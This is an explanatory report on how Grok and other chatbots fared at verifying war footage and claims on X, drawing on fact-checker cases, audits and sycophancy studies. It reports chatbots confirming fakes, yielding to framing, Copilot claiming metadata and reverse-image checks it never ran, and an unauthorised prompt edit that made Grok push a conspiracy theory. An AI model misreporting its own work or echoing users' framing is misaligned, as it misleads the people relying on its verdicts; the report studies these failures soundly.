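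The 5% is probably too low for verification requests as a whole. Wack and Warren's search did not include "is this real?", which Bobek and colleagues list as an example of verification, or questions such as "is this AI?". People would naturally ask these questions about a picture. The coding may have lowered the share further, because Claude saw the text of the post, the query and the answer but not the picture. If somebody posts old footage captioned "India has hit Karachi port" and a user asks whether this is true, the text alone can easily look like a question about an event. A higher share would give media errors more weight in the average. At 20% instead of 5%, the imaginary bot's error rate would rise from 12% to 18%.

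Accuracy figures also depend on whether a study counts posts or replies. Wack and Warren's 51.4% gives each post equal weight, however many people asked about it. DFRLab counted 312 replies from Grok about the airport video alone. A study that counts posts would treat that video as one item among thousands and use Grok's first true or false verdict to represent all 312 replies.

The contradictions that fact-checkers noticed also appear in the larger data. Grok judged 233 of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample both true and false. Most posts in the sample have only one verdict. At most 4,530 have two or more, so Grok contradicted itself on at least 5% of those. Because the sample includes only one request in ten, it will have missed many other contradictions.

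Chatbots probably did worse than average in the wartime cases partly because the events were still unfolding. Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies misinformation, told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with well-debunked theories and often repeated myths, but that language models have no existing body of information about current events. This slightly overstates the problem for Grok, which can search for news, but much of what it finds early in an attack is unreliable.

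Alexios Mantzarlis, who publishes a daily tracker of Grok's fact-checks, takes much the same view in *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026). He writes that Grok's assessments may be "more right than wrong at scale", but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or conflict imagery.

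## What controlled tests of the models show

In a controlled test, the tester picks claims already known to be true or false, fixes the wording of the questions and grades every reply. Because the tester knows how many questions were asked, the test can produce an error rate, which case reports can't. These tests are less realistic, though, because the questions don't appear in a thread with earlier replies and arguments, and the tester usually queries the ordinary chat product or the API version instead of the reply bot on X. The error rate also depends heavily on the claims chosen, since famous hoaxes are easier to judge than new fakes.

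### Full Fact's questions before publication

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims it was about to debunk. While writing a fact-check, a reporter drafted a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before the article appeared. Full Fact asked again after publication. The first round resembles the situation on X, where people ask about a claim while it is still spreading and a fact-check may not exist yet.

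In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before its articles appeared and six afterwards. Many entries in its list name more than one model. Counting each model separately gives these totals:

| Model | Entries before publication | Entries after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

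Full Fact does not say how many claims it asked about, so these figures are not error rates. The comparison between models is more informative, provided they all received the same questions. Grok appears more than twice as often as any other model.

At least 27 of the 33 entries from before publication concern pictures or videos. Grok mostly accepted fakes and false captions, while the Gemini models often made up a different story. For example, Grok said a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro said it came from the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

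Six entries involve supposed scenes from the fighting in the Middle East, and Grok and ChatGPT each got four of them wrong. Grok accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real and said that a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia was in Tel Aviv. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for real footage of Israeli missile defences, and a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier. Both accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

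Both also placed the Glasgow fire of March 2026 in Tel Aviv, the same mistake Grok's reply bot had made on X. ChatGPT named a street and claimed that the video matched footage first posted by an Israeli news outlet on 26 October 2024.

Publishing a fact-check often improved the models' answers. Every model that had accepted a fake picture from a Ryanair flight corrected itself afterwards. Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they gave correct answers about an AI-generated image of burning ambulances and a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins. These citations are good evidence that the articles led to the correct answers, although other coverage could also have appeared in the meantime.

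But the models did not always use the new evidence. Grok still accepted the human chain picture. In another case, it withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that most people never use. It said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were already online, so it doesn't show what the website would have answered earlier. The objection about old models is fair for Gemini 2.5 but weaker for 3.1 Pro, which was in Google's newest generation at the time and still appears seven times in Full Fact's results.

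OpenAI pointed out a more serious problem, which was that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. A model that cannot open a link has to guess from the wording of the question, so some of these errors may be weak evidence of how well the models analyse pictures. Such a model should still have reported that it couldn't see the picture. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment about Grok.

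### NewsGuard's audits and the kind of question asked

For its regular audit, NewsGuard tests each chatbot with 30 prompts, three for each of ten false claims spreading online. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes it is true and requests more detail, and one tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Under the scoring rules of the audit, whose June 2025 edition Talbot and Olson wrote, a reply counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a caveat.

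In that June edition, which covered the Israel–Iran war among other news, 11 chatbots gave 330 replies. They repeated a false claim in 94 replies, gave no useful answer in 38 and debunked the claim in 198.

In September 2025, NewsGuard published results for individual chatbots for the first time, from its August audit. The ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies on average, according to NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025). Perplexity did so in 14 of 30 replies (46.67%), according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. A year earlier, Perplexity had debunked every claim. The article gives figures for all the chatbots except Grok and You.com. Given the 35% average, those two must have repeated false claims in about 20 of their 60 replies, so Grok's rate was probably near a third.

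A score based on 30 prompts is imprecise. Perplexity's score has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and the real uncertainty is larger because three prompts about the same claim are not independent tests. A ten-point gap between chatbots is therefore too small to rank them reliably.

The average had almost doubled from 18% in August 2024, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) led with that increase. But chatbots also stopped declining to answer over that year. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-responses fell from 31% to zero, so the share of replies that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

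In January 2026, the combined rate for 11 chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

None of these percentages is the error rate for ordinary use, because two-thirds of the prompts are leading or malicious. A chatbot that failed on 60% of the malicious prompts and 15% of the rest would score 30%. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the mix by arguing that some real users want support for what they already believe and others want to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but nobody knows whether they make up two-thirds of real questions.

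The audit also contains only false claims, so it does not measure how often chatbots wrongly call accurate posts false. A chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score, although Wack and Warren's work suggests that about half of the posts that users doubt are in fact true.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July 2026 test that left out the malicious prompts. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and the two organisations wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NewsGuard then put the questions to six chatbots, including Grok but not Perplexity. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

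NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which people often use when they don't ask a chatbot. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. This happened more often than a chatbot failed to challenge a false story at all. The stories were limited to written claims, however, and some had been circulating for months.

A chatbot's score depends on what counts as a correct answer. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, then mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk. A stricter test counts any factual error, so a long answer with one wrong date fails even if its main conclusion is right. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports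 that Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found at least one error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

### Photographs and videos of known origin

The most relevant test for pictures comes from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University and is described in CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. In August 2025, researchers gave seven chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, ten news photographs by photojournalists. They asked whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could answer these questions fairly quickly by following the results of a reverse image search.

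In the Tow Center's test of seven chatbots, only 14 of 280 replies (5%) correctly identified a photo's place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did so in just over a quarter of its attempts. If each chatbot received the same number of queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct replies. The Tow Center thought GPT-5 did better partly because it sometimes appeared to run a real reverse image search.

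The standard is strict because it includes naming the photographer, which a user on X rarely needs. The chatbots did best on location, worse on dates and worst on photographers. Some of the mistakes would still have misled users. In a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Grok identified a European number plate but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and answered that the picture showed Venice in Italy. Another chatbot confused a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco with one shelled in Ukraine, because the same description fits both.

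All ten photographs in this test were authentic, so it can reveal false denials, which NewsGuard's audits cannot. Every chatbot called at least one photograph AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high mislabeled six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza because it had found no copy from a news agency, and wrote that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press if it were real.

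*Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata* (Peterka and Bohacek, 2025) tested six language models on news images with recorded origins. It also found weaker results on date and time, though those on location were promising. Newer models were not always more accurate. In a repeat of a geolocation test by the investigative group Bellingcat, described by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, most older models correctly identified a beach as Dutch but named the wrong town, while two newer GPT-5 models placed it in France.

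The Tow Center had also tested whether AI search tools could trace passages to the news articles they came from. The Decoder reports error rates of 37% for Perplexity, the lowest of the eight tools, and 94% for Grok 3. The sources a chatbot names therefore need checking too.

Fabricated videos were even harder for the chatbots to judge. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard made 20 videos of false claims with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. It uploaded them to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, with and without the visible Sora watermark, and asked of each one both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Without the watermark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 38 of 40 replies, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. These figures include replies in which the chatbot declined to judge.

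With the watermark in place, Gemini made no mistakes and ChatGPT failed in 7.5% of replies, but Grok still failed in 30%. In one failed reply, Grok mistook the Sora logo for a broadcaster's name and said the clip appeared to come from "Sora News".

NewsGuard had just made the videos, so no search, including a reverse image search, could have found an earlier copy. But the claims in them were already in NewsGuard's database of falsehoods, so a chatbot could have found reasons for doubt by checking the claims instead of the footage. It could also have said that it was unable to detect AI-generated video, a limit OpenAI acknowledges for ChatGPT. Grok disclosed such a limit in only 13% of tests, the highest share of the three chatbots.

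### What improved the results

In a study led by Matthew DeVerna, giving chatbots better evidence helped much more than using a more elaborate model. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, his team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. The models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each claim, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

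The researchers scored them with macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of a model's uses of that rating that were correct, and recall is the share of claims with that rating that the model found. The two combine as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the six ratings. A perfect model scores 1. Guessing at random among six equally common ratings would score about 0.17.

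Without outside information, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, added only 0.06 on average. With web search, OpenAI's models improved moderately, while Google's often failed to find useful sources. The researchers then built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave the models the most relevant summaries with each claim. The best version reached 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

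The low scores understate how well the models can tell whether a claim is broadly true, because choosing "False" instead of "Pants on Fire" counts as a complete miss. The high score came from a test in which the model received a summary of PolitiFact's article, so it mainly had to read the fact-checkers' work correctly. That result shows that models can apply a good fact-check once they have it, much as Grok did with the Community Note on the fake airport video, but not that they can investigate a new claim.

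Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested a more careful procedure on new posts. They built an AI system that writes Community Notes and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, using posts that users had flagged as possibly misleading. The system collected each post, its context and any images or video thumbnails, and Grok-4-fast then searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note, and dropped 29.0% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead and 6.9% for lack of evidence. When it wrote a note, automatic checks looked for broken links, excessive length and opinionated wording.

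Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes the system published with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but the AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

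These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, and nobody checked all the notes for accuracy. Critical raters marked AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often, but they more often said an AI note was not needed, often because it treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The AI notes did best on health claims and conspiracy theories. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and Li and Bakker suggest adding reverse image search and detection tools.

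### How far the results apply to the bots on X

The Grok model used in a test may differ from the reply bot on X, even if they share a name. In the February version of the paper by Renault and colleagues, API versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than the live bot did. If the same gap existed in 2026, Full Fact's API test would overstate how well the live bot performed. Access to pictures and video could have the opposite effect, since the live bot may be able to open a video on X when a model tested elsewhere receives only the link.

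The time a chatbot spends on a question also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. Grok's reply bot typically answered within about a minute in early 2026. In the Tow Center's test, the slower "Deep Research" and "Extended Thinking" modes produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones. Longer searching doesn't help much if the chatbot is still looking for a text description of a picture.

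The age of the claim probably makes a bigger difference. In mid-July, NPR asked about stories that had first appeared as early as December, whereas X users ask for verification a median of about six hours after a post. DeVerna's team warns that models may do worse on breaking news than on the mostly older claims in its study.

Questions in a thread are also messier than those in a test. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), about a test of six chatbots on emerging news, reports "acute fragility under imperfect prompts". On X, the bot must handle a vague question, other users' arguments and sometimes a user who wants a particular answer. But the thread may also include helpful context, such as a Community Note or a reply from someone who recognises the footage.

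The percentages from these tests don't transfer to X. Grok's 95% failure rate applies to new Sora videos uploaded to a chat, and Perplexity's 47% applies to a set of false claims tested mostly with loaded questions. The weakness with pictures is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in products from several companies, through both chat and API, and with both authentic and fabricated material. To measure it on X, a tester would have to tag the reply bots under a mix of posts known to be accurate and posts known to be false, and grade every public reply.

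## What the errors had in common

False confirmations and false denials look like opposite failures, but in many of the documented cases Grok reached both by the same mistake, which was linking a picture to the wrong event. If that event matched the caption, Grok called the post true. If it didn't, Grok called the picture old or the caption false. The pattern shows when the cases are sorted by what the queried post contained:

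| Queried post | What Grok did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage, false caption | Accepted the caption | Khartoum airport as a Pakistani air base; a Chilean wildfire as Sialkot |
| Real footage, false caption | Changed the place but still got it wrong | A Philadelphia plane crash placed in Bahawalpur; a strike in Gaza placed in Tehran |
| Fabricated footage | Accepted it as real | The deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman; the endless line of missile trucks |
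| Fabricated footage | Accepted it but moved it elsewhere | The fake Tel Aviv airport placed in Beirut |
| Authentic picture, accurate caption | Assigned it to an earlier event | A girl in Gaza placed in Iraq in 2014; the school in Minab placed in Peshawar |
| Authentic picture | Called it staged or AI-generated | The injured survivor at Bondi Beach; the photograph of the Glasgow fire |

Grok named a wrong event in every error in the table except the last. The table leaves out errors that involved no footage, such as the confirmation of the Chinese cargo flight to Iran.

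### Matching pictures to the news

In the replies that fact-checkers quoted at length, Grok often reasoned that the picture matched the news. It said the Philadelphia footage was "aligning with news reports" of the Indian strikes. After the Bondi Beach attack, a deepfake video showed the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, cancelling all Pakistani visas. According to Alt News, Grok replied that the image was authentic because it matched real events, such as a speech Albanese gave at a festival in August 2025. That speech was about Indigenous policy, not visas.

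A small experiment by DW shows how easily this method produces an answer. DW gave Grok an AI-generated image of a burning aircraft hangar and asked where and when it was taken. Grok suggested a small airfield in Salisbury in England, Denver International Airport and Ho Chi Minh City's main airport. All three had had accidents or fires in recent years, so each answer fitted real news.

A match with the news is weak evidence because people who post false footage choose clips that match. Suppose 30% of the clips captioned as a strike on a port are authentic. Authentic clips fit the news reports 95% of the time, and false ones fit 85% of the time. The chance that a clip which fits is authentic is then

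0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) ≈ 0.32

So the match raises the chance from 30% to only 32%. Finding an earlier copy, by contrast, settles the matter.

The news reports that Grok cited were often true. For example, it used true reports of Iranian strikes on Tel Aviv to vouch for a fabricated video of collapsing buildings. It made the same mistake with Indian channels' false reports of an attack on Karachi port. More reliable news would have prevented some of the errors, but Grok would still have treated reports of an event as evidence that a video showed it.

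Recent research on misleading captions mostly tests whether the picture and text are compatible, not where the picture came from. *MiD-VLM* (2026) describes a model that takes an image and its caption, predicts whether somebody has manipulated the pair, and marks the misleading words. Such a check might detect "Sudan" on the tail of a plane that is supposedly in Pakistan. It would not help with an image of a wildfire in Chile captioned "Sialkot" if nothing in the frame contradicts the caption.

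Models also have trouble judging whether an image fits the text that accompanies it. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) asked models to detect a mismatch between image and text, explain it and locate it in the image, and found that even strong commercial models struggled. Grok noticed the "DUNKIN" sign in the Philadelphia footage but dismissed the frame as possibly unrelated. According to DW, it also recognised a ChatGPT watermark on the giant anaconda video and still called the video real. In the hangar experiment, it said that a partly visible TikTok watermark supported the image's authenticity.

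### Firm answers and empty caution

Many of Grok's replies from May 2025 hedged with "likely" and ended with a warning about misinformation. But the warning did not change the verdict, so a reader who wanted a yes or no still got the wrong answer. Grok sounded more certain in the Gaza cases, where it described the girl as "confirmed" to be a Yazidi and told a user that its answers were based on verified sources.

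In the Tow Center's test of seven chatbots on news photographs, described by CJR, the chatbots often wrote "likely" or "appears to be" even when they had correctly recognised a photograph as real, so readers could not rely on cautious wording to spot wrong answers. Some chatbots also claimed to have done checks they had not done. Asked about a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot said it had read the file's metadata, run reverse image searches and consulted copyright records. It concluded that somebody called John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, though the file contained no such metadata.

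Extra reasoning may make answers sound firmer without making them much more accurate. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family on about 13,000 claims. With reasoning switched on, accuracy rose by 2 to 11 percentage points and neutral answers became rarer. In 57% of the 240 responses examined in which two of the models had supported false claims, the model expressed doubt while reasoning. In most of those, it then made small factual errors that led to a confident wrong conclusion. The study did not include Grok, and nobody outside xAI can see any reasoning Grok's reply bot does before it posts.

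### Opposite answers to different users

Before the Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies about the fake airport video confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Call this share *p*, and assume that each reply is an independent draw. Two users then get opposite answers if one receives a confirmation and the other does not, which can happen in two orders:

2 × p × (1 − p) = 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.43

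With five users, the chance that at least one gets a confirmation is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

So a false verdict that appears in fewer than a third of replies will almost certainly turn up in a busy thread, where anyone who wants to believe the video can quote it. "Opposite" is slightly imprecise, because a few of the other replies accepted the damage but named a different airport. If those count as confirmations, *p* is 34%, and the two results are 45% and 87%.

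Under the same assumption, a user who asked five times and took the majority answer would get a false confirmation 18% of the time instead of 31%. This helps only when the bot is right more often than wrong. If it confirmed a fake 60% of the time, the majority of five answers would be wrong 68% of the time.

Treating replies as independent is a simplification, because they share causes. Users who ask at about the same time may get answers based on the same search results, and they can see and repeat each other's wording. Suppose Grok confirms the video 51% of the time with one set of search results and 11% with another, and each set turns up half the time. The average is still 31%, but two users whose answers rest on the same set disagree only 35% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five such users gets a confirmation falls to 71%. If the search results fully determined the verdict,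 users with the same results would never disagree.

In the replies DFRLab collected, two of the earlier ones picked at random will give different answers about 43% of the time, whatever the cause. The figure is less reliable for predicting how often two people who ask at the same moment will get different answers. But some replies contradicted each other within a minute, which suggests that some of the variation remained even then.

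Grok's answers about the airport video were also unusually inconsistent. It gave the same answer about the Iranian general Esmail Qaani in over 170 replies. In the larger sample from early 2026, it contradicted itself on at least 5% of the posts for which researchers had two or more verdicts.

### Reliance on what X users had already posted

According to DFRLab, Grok's replies in the first days of the Israel–Iran war closely reflected the dominant narratives on X. This alone is weak evidence that Grok drew on content from X, since people ask about popular posts and Grok has to discuss whatever they ask about. The Community Note on the airport video is better evidence, because Grok began citing it within a minute of its first recorded appearance. Both reply bots also confirmed the Chinese cargo flight before The Telegraph had reported it, so their sources may well have included the original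 posts.

This reliance gave Grok the right answer about the airport and, through Factnameh's posts and articles, about the school in Minab. But it may also have given Grok false support for the claim that Karachi port had been attacked, which the port's hacked account had announced. Notes could rarely help in this way, because X usually displays them hours after users start asking.

### Did Grok repeat the framing it was given?

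One explanation for these errors is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the view or framing of the person asking instead of checking it. On X, the framing can come from the user who asks, whoever wrote the post in question, or others in the thread, and the evidence differs for each.

Grok accepted many captions as given, including those on the Khartoum and Chile videos. The text around a video can strongly affect the answer even when there is no hoax. In September 2025, an Indian lawyer posted a clip of the politician Bansuri Swaraj reciting a Hindu hymn and joked that members of parliament should have to recite the preamble to the constitution like that. When a user asked what she was reciting, Grok answered that it was the preamble, Alt News reports. The lawyer had not said so, and Grok apparently relied on his text rather than the clip's audio.

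There is also evidence that Grok mirrors its users. Alt News writes that it almost always mimics their tone and language. The most direct evidence comes from xAI, which partly blamed Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025 on an instruction to follow the user's tone and context. The company identified that instruction by experimenting with the prompt, according to the statement reproduced by Willison. But xAI was explaining hateful opinions, and did not say that the same instruction affected verdicts on footage.

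Grok could get a picture's date wrong with or without a leading question. The user who asked whether the photograph of the Gaza girl came from 2014, and whether the account that posted it was a propagandist, got a yes to both, which looks like sycophancy. But another user asked only what year Bernie Sanders's pictures were from, and Grok still gave the wrong year.

In several cases, however, Grok did not go along with the people posting or asking. It contradicted the man who had posted the airport video, and it kept saying that it could not verify the rumour about Qaani, however many users asked. It also placed the Philadelphia footage inland, contrary to the caption. Whenever a chatbot wrongly rejected a picture's caption, it was contradicting the person who had posted the picture.

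Grok doesn't simply agree with posts about war, either. Among the posts on war and geopolitics that received a true or false verdict in Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, Grok called 50.8% true, close to the 51.4% for all topics. Most of the questions gave no hint of the answer the user wanted, because the researchers had searched for phrases such as "is this true". But some users still had an opinion. A language model classed 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no question, and spot-checks showed people tagging Grok to mock whoever wrote a post.

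Grok's change of answer after the Community Note fits sycophancy only loosely. Grok adopted the judgement of other users, but the note was correct, and a careful person would have changed their mind too. To tell whether Grok was deferring to those users or using evidence well, one would need to see how it responds when the displayed note is wrong.

### Experiments on leading questions

Controlled experiments leave little doubt that wording can change a chatbot's answer. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 short factual questions. They asked each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one, and varied how the user expressed the opinion. Every model did best when the opinion was correct and worst when it was incorrect.

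Accuracy fell most, from about 57% to 28%, when the wording presented a wrong answer as shared by the user and the model ("We think the answer is X"). Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, and attributing it to ChatGPT lowered it by less. Accuracy hardly changed when users claimed to be experts themselves or put pressure on the model. Larger models were less swayed by wrong opinions.

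Sathyanathan and colleagues tested something closer to fact-checking. They wrote five requests for each claim, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim was true. Models agreed with claims more often when the request more strongly assumed they were true. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average across all five levels, and 37% to 70% at the most demanding level. Most requests on X resemble the neutral question or the mildly leading one, so the results at those levels are more relevant.

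Adding "right?" to a question can also reduce agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models, including several versions of Grok, on personal choices such as a cat's name. Many newer models agreed less when "right?" was added than when the question was neutral. Grok's agreement rose by 5 percentage points in version 4.20 and 11 in version 4.3, but fell by 3 in version 4.7. When users said they had already settled on a choice, however, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. These questions had no correct answers, so the study doesn't measure how often "right?" leads to a false confirmation. It does show that testing one wording is not enough to establish whether a model is sycophantic.

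None of these experiments used a post with a video and a question from a third person, which is the normal situation on X. There the framing usually comes from the caption, and it could mislead a chatbot even without sycophancy. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) describes how this can happen. It presents a system that checks a claim by having a language model break it into smaller questions. Some of those questions contained the false premise, as in "Which Bollywood movie has won the 1928 Oscar?", and misled the later reasoning. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it turns the caption "Indian navy destroys Karachi port" into a search for news of the attack. It finds reports of the attack but doesn't check where the clip came from.

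In the war cases, framing seems most likely to have had its effect through the caption. The chatbot searches for the event the caption describes and finds results that appear to confirm it. The opinion of the person asking probably matters less, because most users don't express one.

### Weak image matching, missing reports and chance

Weak image matching explains more of the errors than sycophancy does. According to CJR, the chatbots in the Tow Center's test mostly searched for a description of the picture instead of matching the picture itself. Some judged a downloaded photograph to be AI-generated and a screenshot of it to be real, or the reverse. The question was the same each time, so sycophancy doesn't explain the inconsistency. In June 2025, Google's image search tool, Lens, outperformed most of the language models in 500 geolocation tests by Bellingcat, according to GIJN's *Updated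 Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. CJR reports that three OpenAI models did better than Lens.

If a chatbot can't match a picture, it may name the best-known event with a similar description. In the Tow Center's test, most chatbots recognised the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV but named one of his predecessors, often Francis, of whom far more pictures exist. The Gaza errors could have a similar cause, since photographs of starving children in Yemen were widely published in the 2010s. Le Chat, which isn't part of X, also placed one of the Gaza pictures in Yemen, so that answer can be explained without the influence of the thread or X users.

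Full Fact's trial also supports this explanation, because neutrally worded questions still produced many errors about pictures and videos. The support is limited, since the prompts contained links instead of the picture and video files.

A related weakness is the inability to recognise fabricated pictures. In November, RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report about a fake protest photograph made with Google's Gemini. Gemini itself called the photograph genuine, as did Copilot. Rossine Fallorina of the Sigla Research Center, a non-profit, told AFP that such models can produce a likeness but cannot determine whether it differs from reality.

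A shortage of early reports can explain only some of the errors. It fits the airport video, where Grok improved once the note was up, and Full Fact's trial, where many answers improved after publication. But copies of the Khartoum, Chile and Philadelphia footage were online before the conflict began, and the agencies had already published the Gaza photographs. Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* notes that Google's AI tools repeated false claims about footage that Full Fact had already debunked.

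Sometimes the reports exist but the chatbot does not look for them. In January 2026, Wired asked several chatbots about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and one replied, "That didn't happen". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that chatbots can answer questions about recent news but may not be optimised to do so. A day after Charlie Kirk's death, Perplexity stated that he was alive, possibly for the same reason.

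Random variation is the simplest explanation for opposite answers. A language model usually chooses each word partly by chance, so the same request can produce different replies. Seo and colleagues switched this randomness off and got identical answers in five runs on 268 questions. If xAI did the same, Grok would be more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since every user might receive the same false confirmation. Chance can't explain why the wrong answers clustered around Tel Aviv, or why those about Qaani hardly varied. It has the most effect when the evidence makes the possible answers about equally probable for the model.

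These explanations mostly complement each other. Weak image matching kept Grok from identifying the footage's origin, so it took a plausible event from the caption and the news, and chance probably determined which users received the wrong answer. This account fits most of the war cases, but it is inferred from Grok's replies, without access to its internal workings.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

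An experiment could test the account by using clips of known origin, some authentic and some not, and changing one thing at a time:

| What the tester changes | Cause being tested | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The caption: accurate, false or absent | Framing by the post | The verdict follows the caption |
| The question: neutral, "this is real" or "this is fake" | Framing by the asker | The verdict follows the question |
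| Whether the bot receives a link to an earlier copy | Weak image matching | Errors fall when it gets the link |
| The date: before or after somebody publishes the clip's origin | Missing reports | Errors fall after publication |
| Nothing, with the same request repeated | Random variation | The verdict still changes |

The tester needs to know how the bot answers without any framing. Seo and colleagues define their sycophancy rate as

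(answers that change from right to wrong) / (answers that were right without the user's opinion)

where the user's opinion is wrong. This separates framing from ignorance, because a bot that misidentifies a clip even without a caption has not been swayed by one. *SWAY* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user is certain that something is so or certain that it isn't. On X, a tester could write "I'm certain this is Karachi" under one copy of a video and "I'm certain this is not Karachi" under another.

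Testing whether a caption changes Grok's verdict requires repeated requests for each version. If Grok confirms a clip 31% of the time regardless of the caption, one request for each of two captions will produce different verdicts 43% of the time, and a tester could easily mistake that for an effect of the caption. Even with 100 independent replies per version, the difference in confirmation rates would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

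The replies DFRLab counted are a partial version of this experiment, because hundreds of people asked about the same video. But those people chose their own wording and timing, and the thread grew as they asked. The tester would have to post each version in a separate thread so that earlier replies could not affect later ones.

### Errors caused by the company's instructions

A few of Grok's false or misleading statements had a different origin. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast's account asked for a player's statistics, Grok's answer turned to the conspiracy theory, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). DW reported that the same thing happened to a user who asked about the television company HBO. The Trump administration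 had just brought white South Africans to the United States as refugees, and Trump said, without proof, that they faced genocide.

xAI said that somebody had changed the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day without authorisation. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which the company said violated its policies. Whoever made the change had got around the existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Besides publishing its prompts, xAI promised stricter checks on changes and a team that would watch for problems around the clock.

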